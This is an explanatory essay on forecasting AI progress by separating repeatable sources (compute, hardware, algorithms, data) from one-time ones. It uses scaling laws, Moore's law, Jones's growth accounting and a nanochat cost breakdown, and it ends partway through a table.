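# Separating repeatable from one-time sources of past AI progress

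## What counts as AI progress, and why its sources matter for forecasts

AI systems have improved because developers have bought more and better chips, run them for longer, written faster code, found better training methods and gathered better data. A forecaster who extrapolates the overall trend assumes, often without checking, that all of these sources will keep contributing as before. A forecaster can instead estimate how much each source contributed to past progress, judge which ones can produce further gains, and extrapolate only those.

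The two methods can give very different forecasts. Suppose that a measure of AI capability improved 100-fold in four years. A tenfold gain came from a source that can continue at the same pace, and the other tenfold gain came from a source that has now run out. Extending the trend line gives another 100-fold gain over the next four years, while counting only the source that can continue gives a tenfold gain. At that slower pace, capability would improve 1.8-fold a year rather than 3.2-fold, and a 100-fold gain would take eight years instead of four. Both forecasts fit the past equally well, so we can't tell from the curve alone which is right.

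A repeatable source of progress can keep delivering gains at a similar rate over the forecast period. A one-time source raises the level once and then stops adding growth. Many real sources are input-dependent, meaning they deliver gains only while something else, such as spending, keeps growing. A new source may well replace an exhausted one and sustain the trend, but a forecast that relies on this needs separate evidence about how often new sources appear.

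### From training compute to prediction error

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the first and oldest stage of training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In the next stage, post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

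Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, with two used to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

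The compute lowers the pretraining loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. A loss of zero would mean giving every correct token a probability of 100%, which no model can do because text is not fully predictable.

A scaling law is a formula linking the loss to the size of the training run. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along smooth power laws, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A later version, from the team that trained the Chinchilla model in 2022, treats parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated its constants:

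L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first number is a floor that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. With 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio under this fit, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
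| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.173 | 0.356 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each row uses 100 times the compute of the row above it. The first step lowers the loss by 0.20 and the next by 0.09, but each step divides the avoidable error, the part of the loss above the floor, by about 2.3. Because multiplying compute by the same factor cuts avoidable error by the same proportion, analysts measure progress in factors rather than amounts.

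The formula is a local empirical fit, not a theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about scaling laws in general. The Chinchilla team's experiments stopped at models of about 16 billion parameters, so the lower two rows are extrapolations. The constants are also easy to get wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues traced errors in the original fit to an optimiser that stopped too early and to rounding in the published numbers. That fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20.

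Experiments can miss a scaling law if they try too few combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training starts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models and saw no law with four combinations per model size, and got an accurate one only with 256. This matters when crediting progress to its sources, because a new method will look better than it is if the old method it is compared with had poor settings.

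### A common currency for hardware and software

Developers can lower a model's loss or raise its test scores by using more compute or by getting more from the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as any improvement in algorithms or data that reaches the same capability with less training compute. This definition counts very different improvements in the same unit, training compute saved.

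*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to convert an improvement into an equivalent increase in compute. Researchers first train a model as well as possible with compute C and record its score. They then apply the improvement at the same C and record the higher score. Finally, they estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach that higher score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. It was devised for techniques that developers apply after pretraining, but it also works for a new architecture or a cleaner dataset.

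A hypothetical model scores 60% on a test after 10²³ FLOP of training, and 70% with the same compute and better-filtered data. Reaching 70% with the old data would have taken 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. If the developer also quadruples the training compute, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gains) rises 20-fold, from 10²³ to 4 × 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The factors multiply rather than add because the better data makes every FLOP more effective, including the added ones.

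Logarithms turn products into sums, which are easier to divide into shares. In base ten, the logarithms of 4 and 5 are 0.60 and 0.70, which add up to 1.30, the logarithm of 20. A source's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, which here gives 46% for the extra compute and 54% for the data. In the opening example, each source has a log share of exactly one half. Calling that share "half of the progress" can easily mislead, because losing it cuts the next four years' gain from 100-fold to tenfold.

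The same arithmetic applies to growth rates. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. They warn that the uncertainties also compound, and other researchers' estimates of the algorithmic factor range from barely above 1 to far higher. With the paper's numbers, investment has a log share of 38%. If investment stayed constant, the yearly factor would fall from 11.25 to 4.5.

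The growth rates from different sources of progress add, a fact that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses in its derivation of effective compute. This means the reciprocals of their doubling times also add. If one source doubles effective compute every 12 months and another doubles it every 24 months, together they double it every 8 months. When the faster source runs out, the doubling time rises from 8 months to 24.

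The discussion above assumes, for simplicity, that an improvement has the same compute-equivalent gain in small and large training runs. If the gain varies with scale, a single number is accurate only at the scale where it was measured.

### Loss, capability index and time horizon

Pretraining loss is the most precise of the usual measures of AI progress, but the furthest from what people want to know. Its value depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so losses from different setups are not comparable. Loss also fails to track capability when the training data changes. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but that evidence holds only for models with the same pretraining data, and better data is one of the main things developers have spent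 money on. Loss is an even less reliable guide to performance on any particular task. When they re-examined published results, they found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

A capability index measures progress from test results. Single benchmarks make poor long-run measures because models soon score close to 100% on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and close to 100% when capability is far higher. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares benchmarks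 with a third model.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A "100-fold" improvement has no meaning on this scale, and GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers can also inflate the score by tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. A single number hides specialisation too. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding test and lower than predicted on one involving images.

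A deeper objection is that index points may not be evenly spaced. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. If that is right, dividing index points among sources could misstate how much each contributed. For example, if a point gained recently represents more real improvement than a point gained in 2023, the sources active recently get too little credit. The objection is much less of a problem for forecasts of when models will reach a given score.

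Time horizon has a more natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, which is usually far less.

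Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, a larger factor than either source contributed in the opening example. The slope of a trend across many models is more certain than any one model's horizon. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since moved to longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful,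 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why a split belongs to its yardstick

The yardsticks can be roughly converted into one another. Ho and colleagues found that their index rises with the logarithm of training compute within a family of similar models, and that it also tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well. Combining the two fits implies that the time horizon grows roughly as effective compute to the power 0.62. A 100-fold longer horizon would then correspond to about 1,700 times more effective compute, though this estimate ranges from about 500 to 33,000 depending on which of three model families is used for the first fit.

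Log shares change from one yardstick to another when a source improves results more on one than the other, as software improvements often do. If the conversion only multiplied every source's logarithm by 0.62, the shares would stay the same. Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results that fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned scientific dataset was worth about 5 times more training compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. If training compute had grown 100-fold over the same period, the cleaned data would have a log share of 26% on the first set of benchmarks and at least 48% on the second. The widest spread they found was for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gain was equivalent to more than 3,900 times more training compute at that task, but there was no gain on many other language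 benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so an account based on pretraining loss necessarily gives it no share of progress, however much it lengthens the time horizon. Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, but not on a test that gave models no external tools. The comparison data for that test covered only about a year, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Still, an analyst has to choose a measure before dividing up the progress, and a share calculated for one measure can't be assumed to hold for another.

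One source of AI progress is training compute, which depends on the number of chips, the length of the run and the budget for both. Chips have also become faster through number formats that use fewer bits, circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic, and smaller transistors. Engineers have written better kernels, the low-level programs that carry out one operation on a chip, and have raised utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. The software sources are new algorithms, better data, reinforcement learning, and longer reasoning, in which a model produces many intermediate tokens before it answers.

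## How to tell a repeatable source from a one-time one

These sources differ in how long they can keep raising effective compute. An analyst can compare them by tracking each source's log gain, which is the base-ten logarithm of the factor by which it has raised effective compute since some starting date. A source contributes to growth only while its log gain is rising.

The log gain of a repeatable source rises by a similar amount every year, which changes the growth rate, while that of a one-time source rises to some value and stays there, which changes only the level. If a source depends on an input, its log gain follows the logarithm of that input. For example, if training compute is proportional to spending, doubling the budget every year doubles the compute every year. A budget that stays at a record high adds nothing to growth, and one that rises by the same number of dollars each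 year adds less and less because the percentage increase shrinks.

Few one-time sources deliver their whole gain at once. Suppose that a source can deliver at most a 100-fold gain (a log gain of 2), and that developers achieve half of the remaining log gain every two years. After t years its log gain is 2 × (1 − 2^(−t/2)). A second, repeatable source delivers a 3.2-fold gain every two years.

| Years | Saturating source, gain since the start | Saturating source, gain in the period | Repeatable source, gain in the period | Both, gain in the period |
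|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2–4 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 4–6 | 56 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 6–8 | 75 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 8–10 | 87 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

In the first four years, the two sources together produce a 316-fold gain, and the saturating source accounts for 60% of it on a log scale. In the next four years, they produce a 24-fold gain, and the saturating source accounts for 27% on the same scale. An analyst who assumed the 60% share would continue would attribute most future growth to the saturating source just as it was running out.

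### Four questions to ask of any source

Since past growth alone can't settle which kind of source produced it, an analyst needs to know more about the source itself:

1. Is there a physical or logical ceiling?
2. How much headroom is left (the factor still to be gained before the ceiling), and how long will it last at the recent pace?
3. What input must keep growing?
4. How regularly have successors arrived when earlier sources ran out?

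Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, worked through the first two questions in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The number of components on the most complex chips had doubled about every year since 1959, a rise of roughly 65,000-fold. Moore attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. He saw no reason for progress in chip size or line width to slow down soon. But the best designs already packed components almost as tightly as possible, so he estimated that cleverness could contribute only another factor of four.

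At its average pace since 1959, cleverness would have yielded the remaining factor of four, or two doublings, in about five years and then run out. The other two sources had together produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that by the end of the decade chip complexity would double about every two years instead of every year.

In *No Exponential is Forever* (2003), Moore judged that he had got the new slope about right but the timing wrong. He had expected a new type of memory chip to keep the yearly doubling going until 1980, but the chip proved prone to errors and the slowdown began almost at once. His split therefore gave a good long-run rate, even though he overestimated the headroom.

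Ceilings are most reliable when they follow from a definition. Utilization can't exceed 100%, and a number format can't use less than one bit, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out. Limits inferred from current techniques are much less reliable. Moore recalled thinking that lines on a chip would never get much narrower than one micron, and later that a quarter of a micron might be the limit, because it is hard to print details smaller than the wavelength of light. By 2003 the industry was mass-producing chips with 90-nanometre (0.09-micron) technology.

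A source that has run smoothly for decades can look less repeatable once we ask what inputs it needed. Chip density doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The steady growth in chip density depended on steady growth in research effort, so anyone who extrapolates it is also assuming that research effort will keep growing.

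### A precedent from growth economics

Economists have faced the same problem with national income. US income per person grew by about 1.8% a year for 125 years, and many economists took this as a sign that it could grow at that rate indefinitely. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) pointed to two trends that had to end eventually. Between 1950 and 1993 the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years, but people can't spend their whole lives in school. In the five largest advanced economies, the share of workers doing research rose more than fourfold, but that share can't exceed 100%.

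In words, Jones's equation is:

growth in output per hour = effect of capital intensity + effect of moving workers between production and research + (return to a year of schooling × yearly rise in schooling) + γ × (growth in the share of workers doing research + growth in the labour force)

The parameter γ measures how strongly output eventually responds to the number of researchers. Jones took a 7% return per year of schooling from wage studies and found that the terms add up to the observed growth if γ is 0.268. For example, the research share grew by 3.63% a year, so it contributed 0.268 × 3.63, or 0.97 percentage points.

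| Source of US growth, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.63 | 32% |
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.97 | 49% |
| Growing labour force | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital intensity and movement of workers | 0.08 | 3% |
| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

Once education and the research share level off, only the labour force term remains, and growth falls from 2% a year to about 0.3%. Output per hour would then take more than 200 years to double instead of 35. Jones calls the faster phase a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a balanced growth path, which an economy can follow forever. Each rise in schooling or the research share only raises the level of income, but a long series of such rises produces a growth rate that looks permanent. So even a smooth trend that lasts a century is weak evidence that its sources are repeatable.

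The exact split is less certain than it looks in the table, because Jones chose the value of γ that made the terms add up. His separate statistical estimates of γ range from 0.05 to 0.33, which would make the labour force's share 3% to 20%. The slowdown could also be very gradual. In one middle case, productivity growth takes about 26 years to fall by half after the research share stops rising, but under other assumptions it takes from 3 to 82 years.

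*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) updated the account with similar results. Jones attributed 0.5 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth to education, 0.7 to research intensity, 0.3 to population, and most of the rest to higher employment and better use of talent. By then American schooling had almost stopped rising. Productivity growth in US private business had also fallen, from 1.1% a year before 2003 to 0.6% afterwards. The theory would predict this, but growth in research employment had slowed too, and the productivity figures can't separate the two causes.

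### Can a stream of one-time gains be repeatable?

Jones himself gave a good reason to doubt such forecasts. Much of nineteenth-century US growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital, which also could not rise forever. When that rise ended, growth did not slow, because education and research replaced it as sources of growth. In 2023 he suggested that growth may have stayed at 2% for so long because a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the semiconductor, arrived every few decades.

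This section's whole method is biased towards predicting a slowdown. Every individual gain is one-time, since nobody can switch to the same invention twice. An analyst who examines the known sources one by one will find a ceiling on each, but can't list successors that nobody has invented yet. Anyone who assumed that nothing would replace each chipmaking technique as it neared its limit would have repeatedly predicted the end of Moore's law too early.

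The chip industry did find replacements. Moore's examples include a polishing process from IBM that let manufacturers stack more than two or three layers of metal wiring, and deliberately strained silicon, which makes transistors faster. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, keeping up with Moore's law meant delivering breakthroughs every year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI research similarly in a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute, often with small gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes with medium gains of about twofold, and once in a while with gains of about tenfold.

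If successors arrive regularly, an analyst should extrapolate the stream of gains rather than any individual gain. A stream of many small gains can be extrapolated much more reliably than a stream of a few large ones. Suppose two sources each delivered about a 100-fold gain over the last four years, one through 25 gains of 1.2-fold and the other through two gains of tenfold, and that new gains arrive randomly and independently at the same average rate as before. Over the next four years, the first source has roughly a 70% chance of producing between 20 and 30 gains, for a total gain of between 38-fold and 237-fold. The second has a 14% chance of producing no gains and another 14% chance of producing at least a 10,000-fold gain.

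Even this comparison is too favorable to the source with two large gains, because it treats the average rate as known, and two events are too few to estimate it well. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models the progress of a technology as a steady trend plus random shocks, and attributes forecast error to misjudging the trend and to future shocks. If the yearly shocks are independent, misjudging the trend contributes half of the error variance in a four-year forecast based on a four-year record, but only a fifth with a 16-year record.

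The gains also have to be independent in practice. If 25 small improvements all required ever larger experiments, they could all stop when the budget for experiments stopped growing.

A pipeline of known successors is further evidence that a source of progress is repeatable. In 2003 Moore could name several successors to existing chip technology that were already in laboratories, including a transistor with a gate on three sides and a prototype machine for printing with extreme ultraviolet light. He expected conventional shrinking to last another 8 to 12 years. A forecaster could rely on that pipeline for roughly a decade, but would have needed other evidence to forecast further. Moore's law may have been less regular than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) questions how well it matched the industry's performance, and notes that companies helped make it come true by using it to set their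 production goals.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, is a small public example of a stream in AI. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It then barely moved until July, and many people might have concluded by then that the source was exhausted, but it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within the next three months. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, after a 0.6-second improvement that djdumpling (2026) describes in *modded nanoGPT WR*.

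Progress resumed but much more slowly, with a 15-fold gain in under a year followed by a 2.2-fold gain over the next 16 months. If the earlier pace had continued, the record would have been about five seconds or less. The later gains also depend on continued work. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so halving the time would cost about $170,000 even if the cost of each 1% step stayed the same. AI agents may change that cost, and by April 2026 METR had listed four recent records credited to them. The contest measures elapsed time on one fixed setup, so faster code and lower-precision arithmetic count alongside better algorithms.

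Over a longer period, progress in pretraining algorithms looks more like a few large gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Two changes account for 88% of it on a log scale: the move to the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The other changes it counts give only a 2.6-fold gain combined. The paper extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and does not count improvements in data, so it may miss some smaller gains.

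This seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's account, but the two may be counting different things. Amodei includes more efficient use of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author claims no expertise in training models, argues that engineers often do such work just to restore the utilization they lost by moving to new chips or larger clusters. If so, a company could truthfully report a constant stream of improvements that adds nothing to its long-run growth.

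### Hard cases

Longer training runs are a one-time source of progress, though there is still some room to extend them. Extending a run from one month to four quadruples its compute. Quadrupling it again would take a 16-month run, and during that time a rival could start later with better chips and methods.

Progress from larger budgets depends on growth in spending, which the economy limits. Although Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay, forecast very fast progress this decade, it listed rising spending among its "one-time gains", along with specialised chips and lower-precision number formats. It projected that computing clusters would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which budgets could grow little faster than the economy. If investment grew 2.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a developer spending $10 billion would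 reach $1 trillion in about five years. If its budget then grew by 2% a year, spending would multiply by 1.02 each year instead of 2.5.

An invention whose benefit grows with scale combines a one-time discovery with an input-dependent gain. Gundlach and colleagues consider developers who keep enlarging the same kind of Transformer without changing its design. Their algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, the older architecture that the Transformer replaced, but not at all when measured against a basic Transformer. The developers discover nothing new, and the apparent improvement would end as soon as training compute stopped growing.

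Research done by AI could be a one-time source of progress or a repeatable one. In Jones's model, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually raise output about 1.85-fold, but would not change the long-run growth rate. The 1.85 figure is for the US economy and may not hold for AI research, but the same reasoning applies if AI systems multiply the research workforce only once. If each generation of AI enlarges the effective workforce again, research effort keeps growing and progress can continue. Jones thinks AI could raise economic growth this way, but he warns of bottlenecks and notes that neither the steam engine nor electricity raised the trend rate of US growth.

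Whether a source is repeatable or one-time depends on the forecast period. Moore estimated in 1975 that cleverness had about five years left, so it was repeatable in a forecast to 1977 and one-time in a forecast to 1985. In Jones's account, researchers were still less than 1% of the labour force in 1993, and at its past pace that share would take about 135 years to reach 100%. That ceiling was no reason to expect a slowdown within 20 years, although rising costs might have been. An analyst should therefore put a date on the label, such as "repeatable until 2030", and state the headroom and yearly pace used to calculate it.

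## How to write the account without counting a gain twice

An analyst needs to know how much a source has already contributed before judging its pace and headroom. Published estimates of a source's share of progress often come without a calculation. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. That may be a reasonable guess, but nobody can check it without knowing how progress is measured, which years it covers, and which improvements count as algorithms.

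An account makes those choices explicit. It lists the sources with a factor for each, and the factors should multiply to the total improvement. An analyst can write one in five steps:

1. Choose a yardstick, a period and a reference system, meaning the older model or training setup that marks the starting point.
2. List the sources, with a rule for improvements that could belong to more than one.
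3. Estimate each source's contribution as a factor, using the same unit throughout.
4. Multiply the factors and compare the product with the observed total.
5. Convert the factors to log shares and yearly growth rates.

The unit of the total determines which sources belong in the account. Cheaper chips and higher utilization count toward a fall in the dollar cost of reaching a given score, but not toward a fall in the FLOP needed, which they don't change. The factors should also apply to models of similar size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that one group of algorithmic changes gave small models a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5, while another group, which mainly benefits large training runs, made the smallest models worse.

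The comparison in step 4 tests the account only if the analyst estimated every factor independently. A product below the total suggests a missing source, and a product above it suggests that some gain was counted twice. But when analysts have no estimate for one of the sources, they often assign it whatever the others leave unexplained. The product then matches the total automatically, and this residual absorbs the errors in all the other factors. If the true hardware factor is 5 and the analyst uses 10, the residual comes out at half its true size.

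### Two ways to count a gain twice

In one of two cases Steven Byrnes describes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Connecting them causes delays, and utilization drops to 40% until engineers improve the software and bring it back to 60%. This makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, so the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain.

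Suppose the company doubled its chips, utilization fell by a third, and engineers then restored it. Training compute per day has doubled, because twice as many chips run at the original utilization. Multiplying 2 for chips by 1.5 for engineering gives 3, because it leaves out the loss that the engineers repaired. The full calculation is 2 × 0.67 × 1.5 = 2. Byrnes would omit both the loss and the repair, and count the whole gain as more compute. If this happened every year, the faulty account would overstate four years of progress about fivefold.

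In the second case, a company moves to a new chip that runs efficiently in a lower-precision number format. Its engineers adapt the training software so that the model loses little accuracy, and the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3. That saving already appears in the chip's higher peak speed per dollar. An analyst who also lists it as a software gain will record a total gain of 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69.

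This saving required both the chip and the software, so the analyst needs a rule for which category to count it under. Byrnes counts it under hardware. The choice matters for forecasts, because a saving that needed a new number format looks more repeatable than it is when it is counted as algorithmic progress.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Byrnes uses these cases to explain a widely quoted estimate from Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei calls an innovation a 2x "compute multiplier" if it lets a developer reach the same score for $5 million instead of $10 million. A 2020 paper by his team had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. He thought the pace had probably risen a lot since then, and guessed that it had reached about 4x a year.

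A gain of 4x a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000-fold, since three of the tenfold multipliers Amodei mentions would already make 1,000. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, probably contributed less than a tenfold gain. That leaves a factor of at least 300 for better data, methods for handling longer texts, and faster code. Because code can only be made so much faster, Byrnes suspects that much of the remainder is double counting, though he says he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

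Commenters on the post offered two other explanations. The first is that the multipliers include better training data. Byrnes replies that Amodei's description mentions architecture and more efficient use of hardware, but not data. The second is that Amodei was describing only the current rate. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up so much, because the easiest improvements should have come first, but a commenter points to the growing number of researchers. Amodei's essay gives some support to the second explanation. Although it also treats 4x as the normal pace for 2023 and 2024, two years at that pace make only a 16-fold gain.

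A simpler reading is that Amodei's 4x is the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year from all causes, including cheaper computation. This is probably what he means, because just before guessing 4x he notes that the 1.68x figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware". He also notes that new generations of hardware have the same effect as a compute multiplier. If so, the estimate need not count anything twice, but anyone who treats it as an algorithmic factor and multiplies it by a separate hardware factor will count cheaper computation twice. For example, multiplying it by 1.5 a year for computation per dollar, the figure Genewein and colleagues use, turns a 256-fold gain over four years into a 1,296-fold one.

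### Why separate factors may not multiply

Even when no gain appears twice, multiplying factors from separate experiments can give the wrong total. Suppose it costs $12,000 to train a model to a certain score. A new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, cuts the cost to $6,000 on its own, and better data alone cuts it to $4,000. Multiplying the separate factors, 2 and 3, gives a total of 6 and a predicted cost of $2,000 with both. If the actual cost with both is $1,000, the two improvements reinforce each other and the total factor is 12. Improvements can also overlap, as when two methods of removing duplicate text each halve the cost alone but still only halve it together.

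When improvements reinforce each other, their shares depend on which one the analyst credits first:

| Order of crediting | Optimizer's factor | Data's factor | Optimizer's log share | Data's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer first | 2 | 6 | 28% | 72% |
| Data first | 4 | 3 | 56% | 44% |
| Average of both orders | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42% | 58% |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each source's contribution over every possible order. Ho and colleagues used it to divide progress in language models between compute and algorithms, and attributed the larger share to compute. The shares always add up to 100%, but the method needs a lot of data. With four sources, an analyst would need results for 16 combinations.

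The average is a fair way to share credit for past progress, but it may not be the right number for a forecast. If the optimizer was a one-time invention and data keeps improving, future data gains will all come with the new optimizer in place. Data's factor of 6 is then a better guide than the average of 4.2, if the next data improvement interacts with the optimizer in the same way.

Some sources of progress produce gains only in combination. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that the tasks people now write for reinforcement learning would have been useless before researchers invented the training method that uses them. The question of which caused more of the progress has no clear answer.

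The same problem arises in a current dispute over how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in R&D compute, which is all the compute a developer uses for research, experiments and training. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If both inputs grow fourfold, progress grows fourfold, and labour accounts for 55% of that growth in log terms. But Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute. Someone asking what would have happened without AI could therefore credit AI with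 some of compute's share as well.

A source's share of progress can fall even when the source isn't slowing down. MIT CSAIL explains that in Ho and colleagues' results, the share from algorithms fell over time because compute grew faster, although algorithms improved at a roughly constant pace. If algorithms contribute a threefold gain every year and compute's yearly growth rises from threefold to ninefold, algorithms' share of the total gain, measured in logarithms, falls from a half to a third. A forecast should therefore start from each source's yearly rate, not its share.

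### A worked example: nanochat

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is a small open-source program for training language models. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes using it to match the performance of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on CORE, a score that combines 22 benchmarks. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which at $8 an hour each cost about $43,000. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips. Renting all eight costs about $24 an hour, so the run cost $73, roughly 600 times less.

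Byrnes suggests how this factor of 600 might divide among four sources:

| Source | Factor over seven years | Log share | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | 1.29 |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | 1.26 |
| Optimizations (faster code and lower precision) | 2.5 | 14% | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | 1.35 |
| Total | 600 | 100% | 2.49 |

If all four sources recur, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 will keep falling 2.5-fold a year, to about 12 cents after seven more years. Without further optimizations, it will fall 2.2-fold a year, to about 30 cents over the same period. If only the gains from hardware and algorithms recur, it will fall 1.6-fold a year, to about $2.40.

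The hardware factor comes from an Epoch AI estimate that computation per dollar grows by 30% a year. The other three are guesses that Byrnes chose to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so the matching total is not evidence that they are right.

Public records allow a partial check. The cost of a training run is its training compute divided by the FLOP that a dollar buys in practice, which is the chip's peak FLOP per dollar multiplied by utilization. An account based on these three quantities can't have gaps or overlaps:

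| Quantity | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
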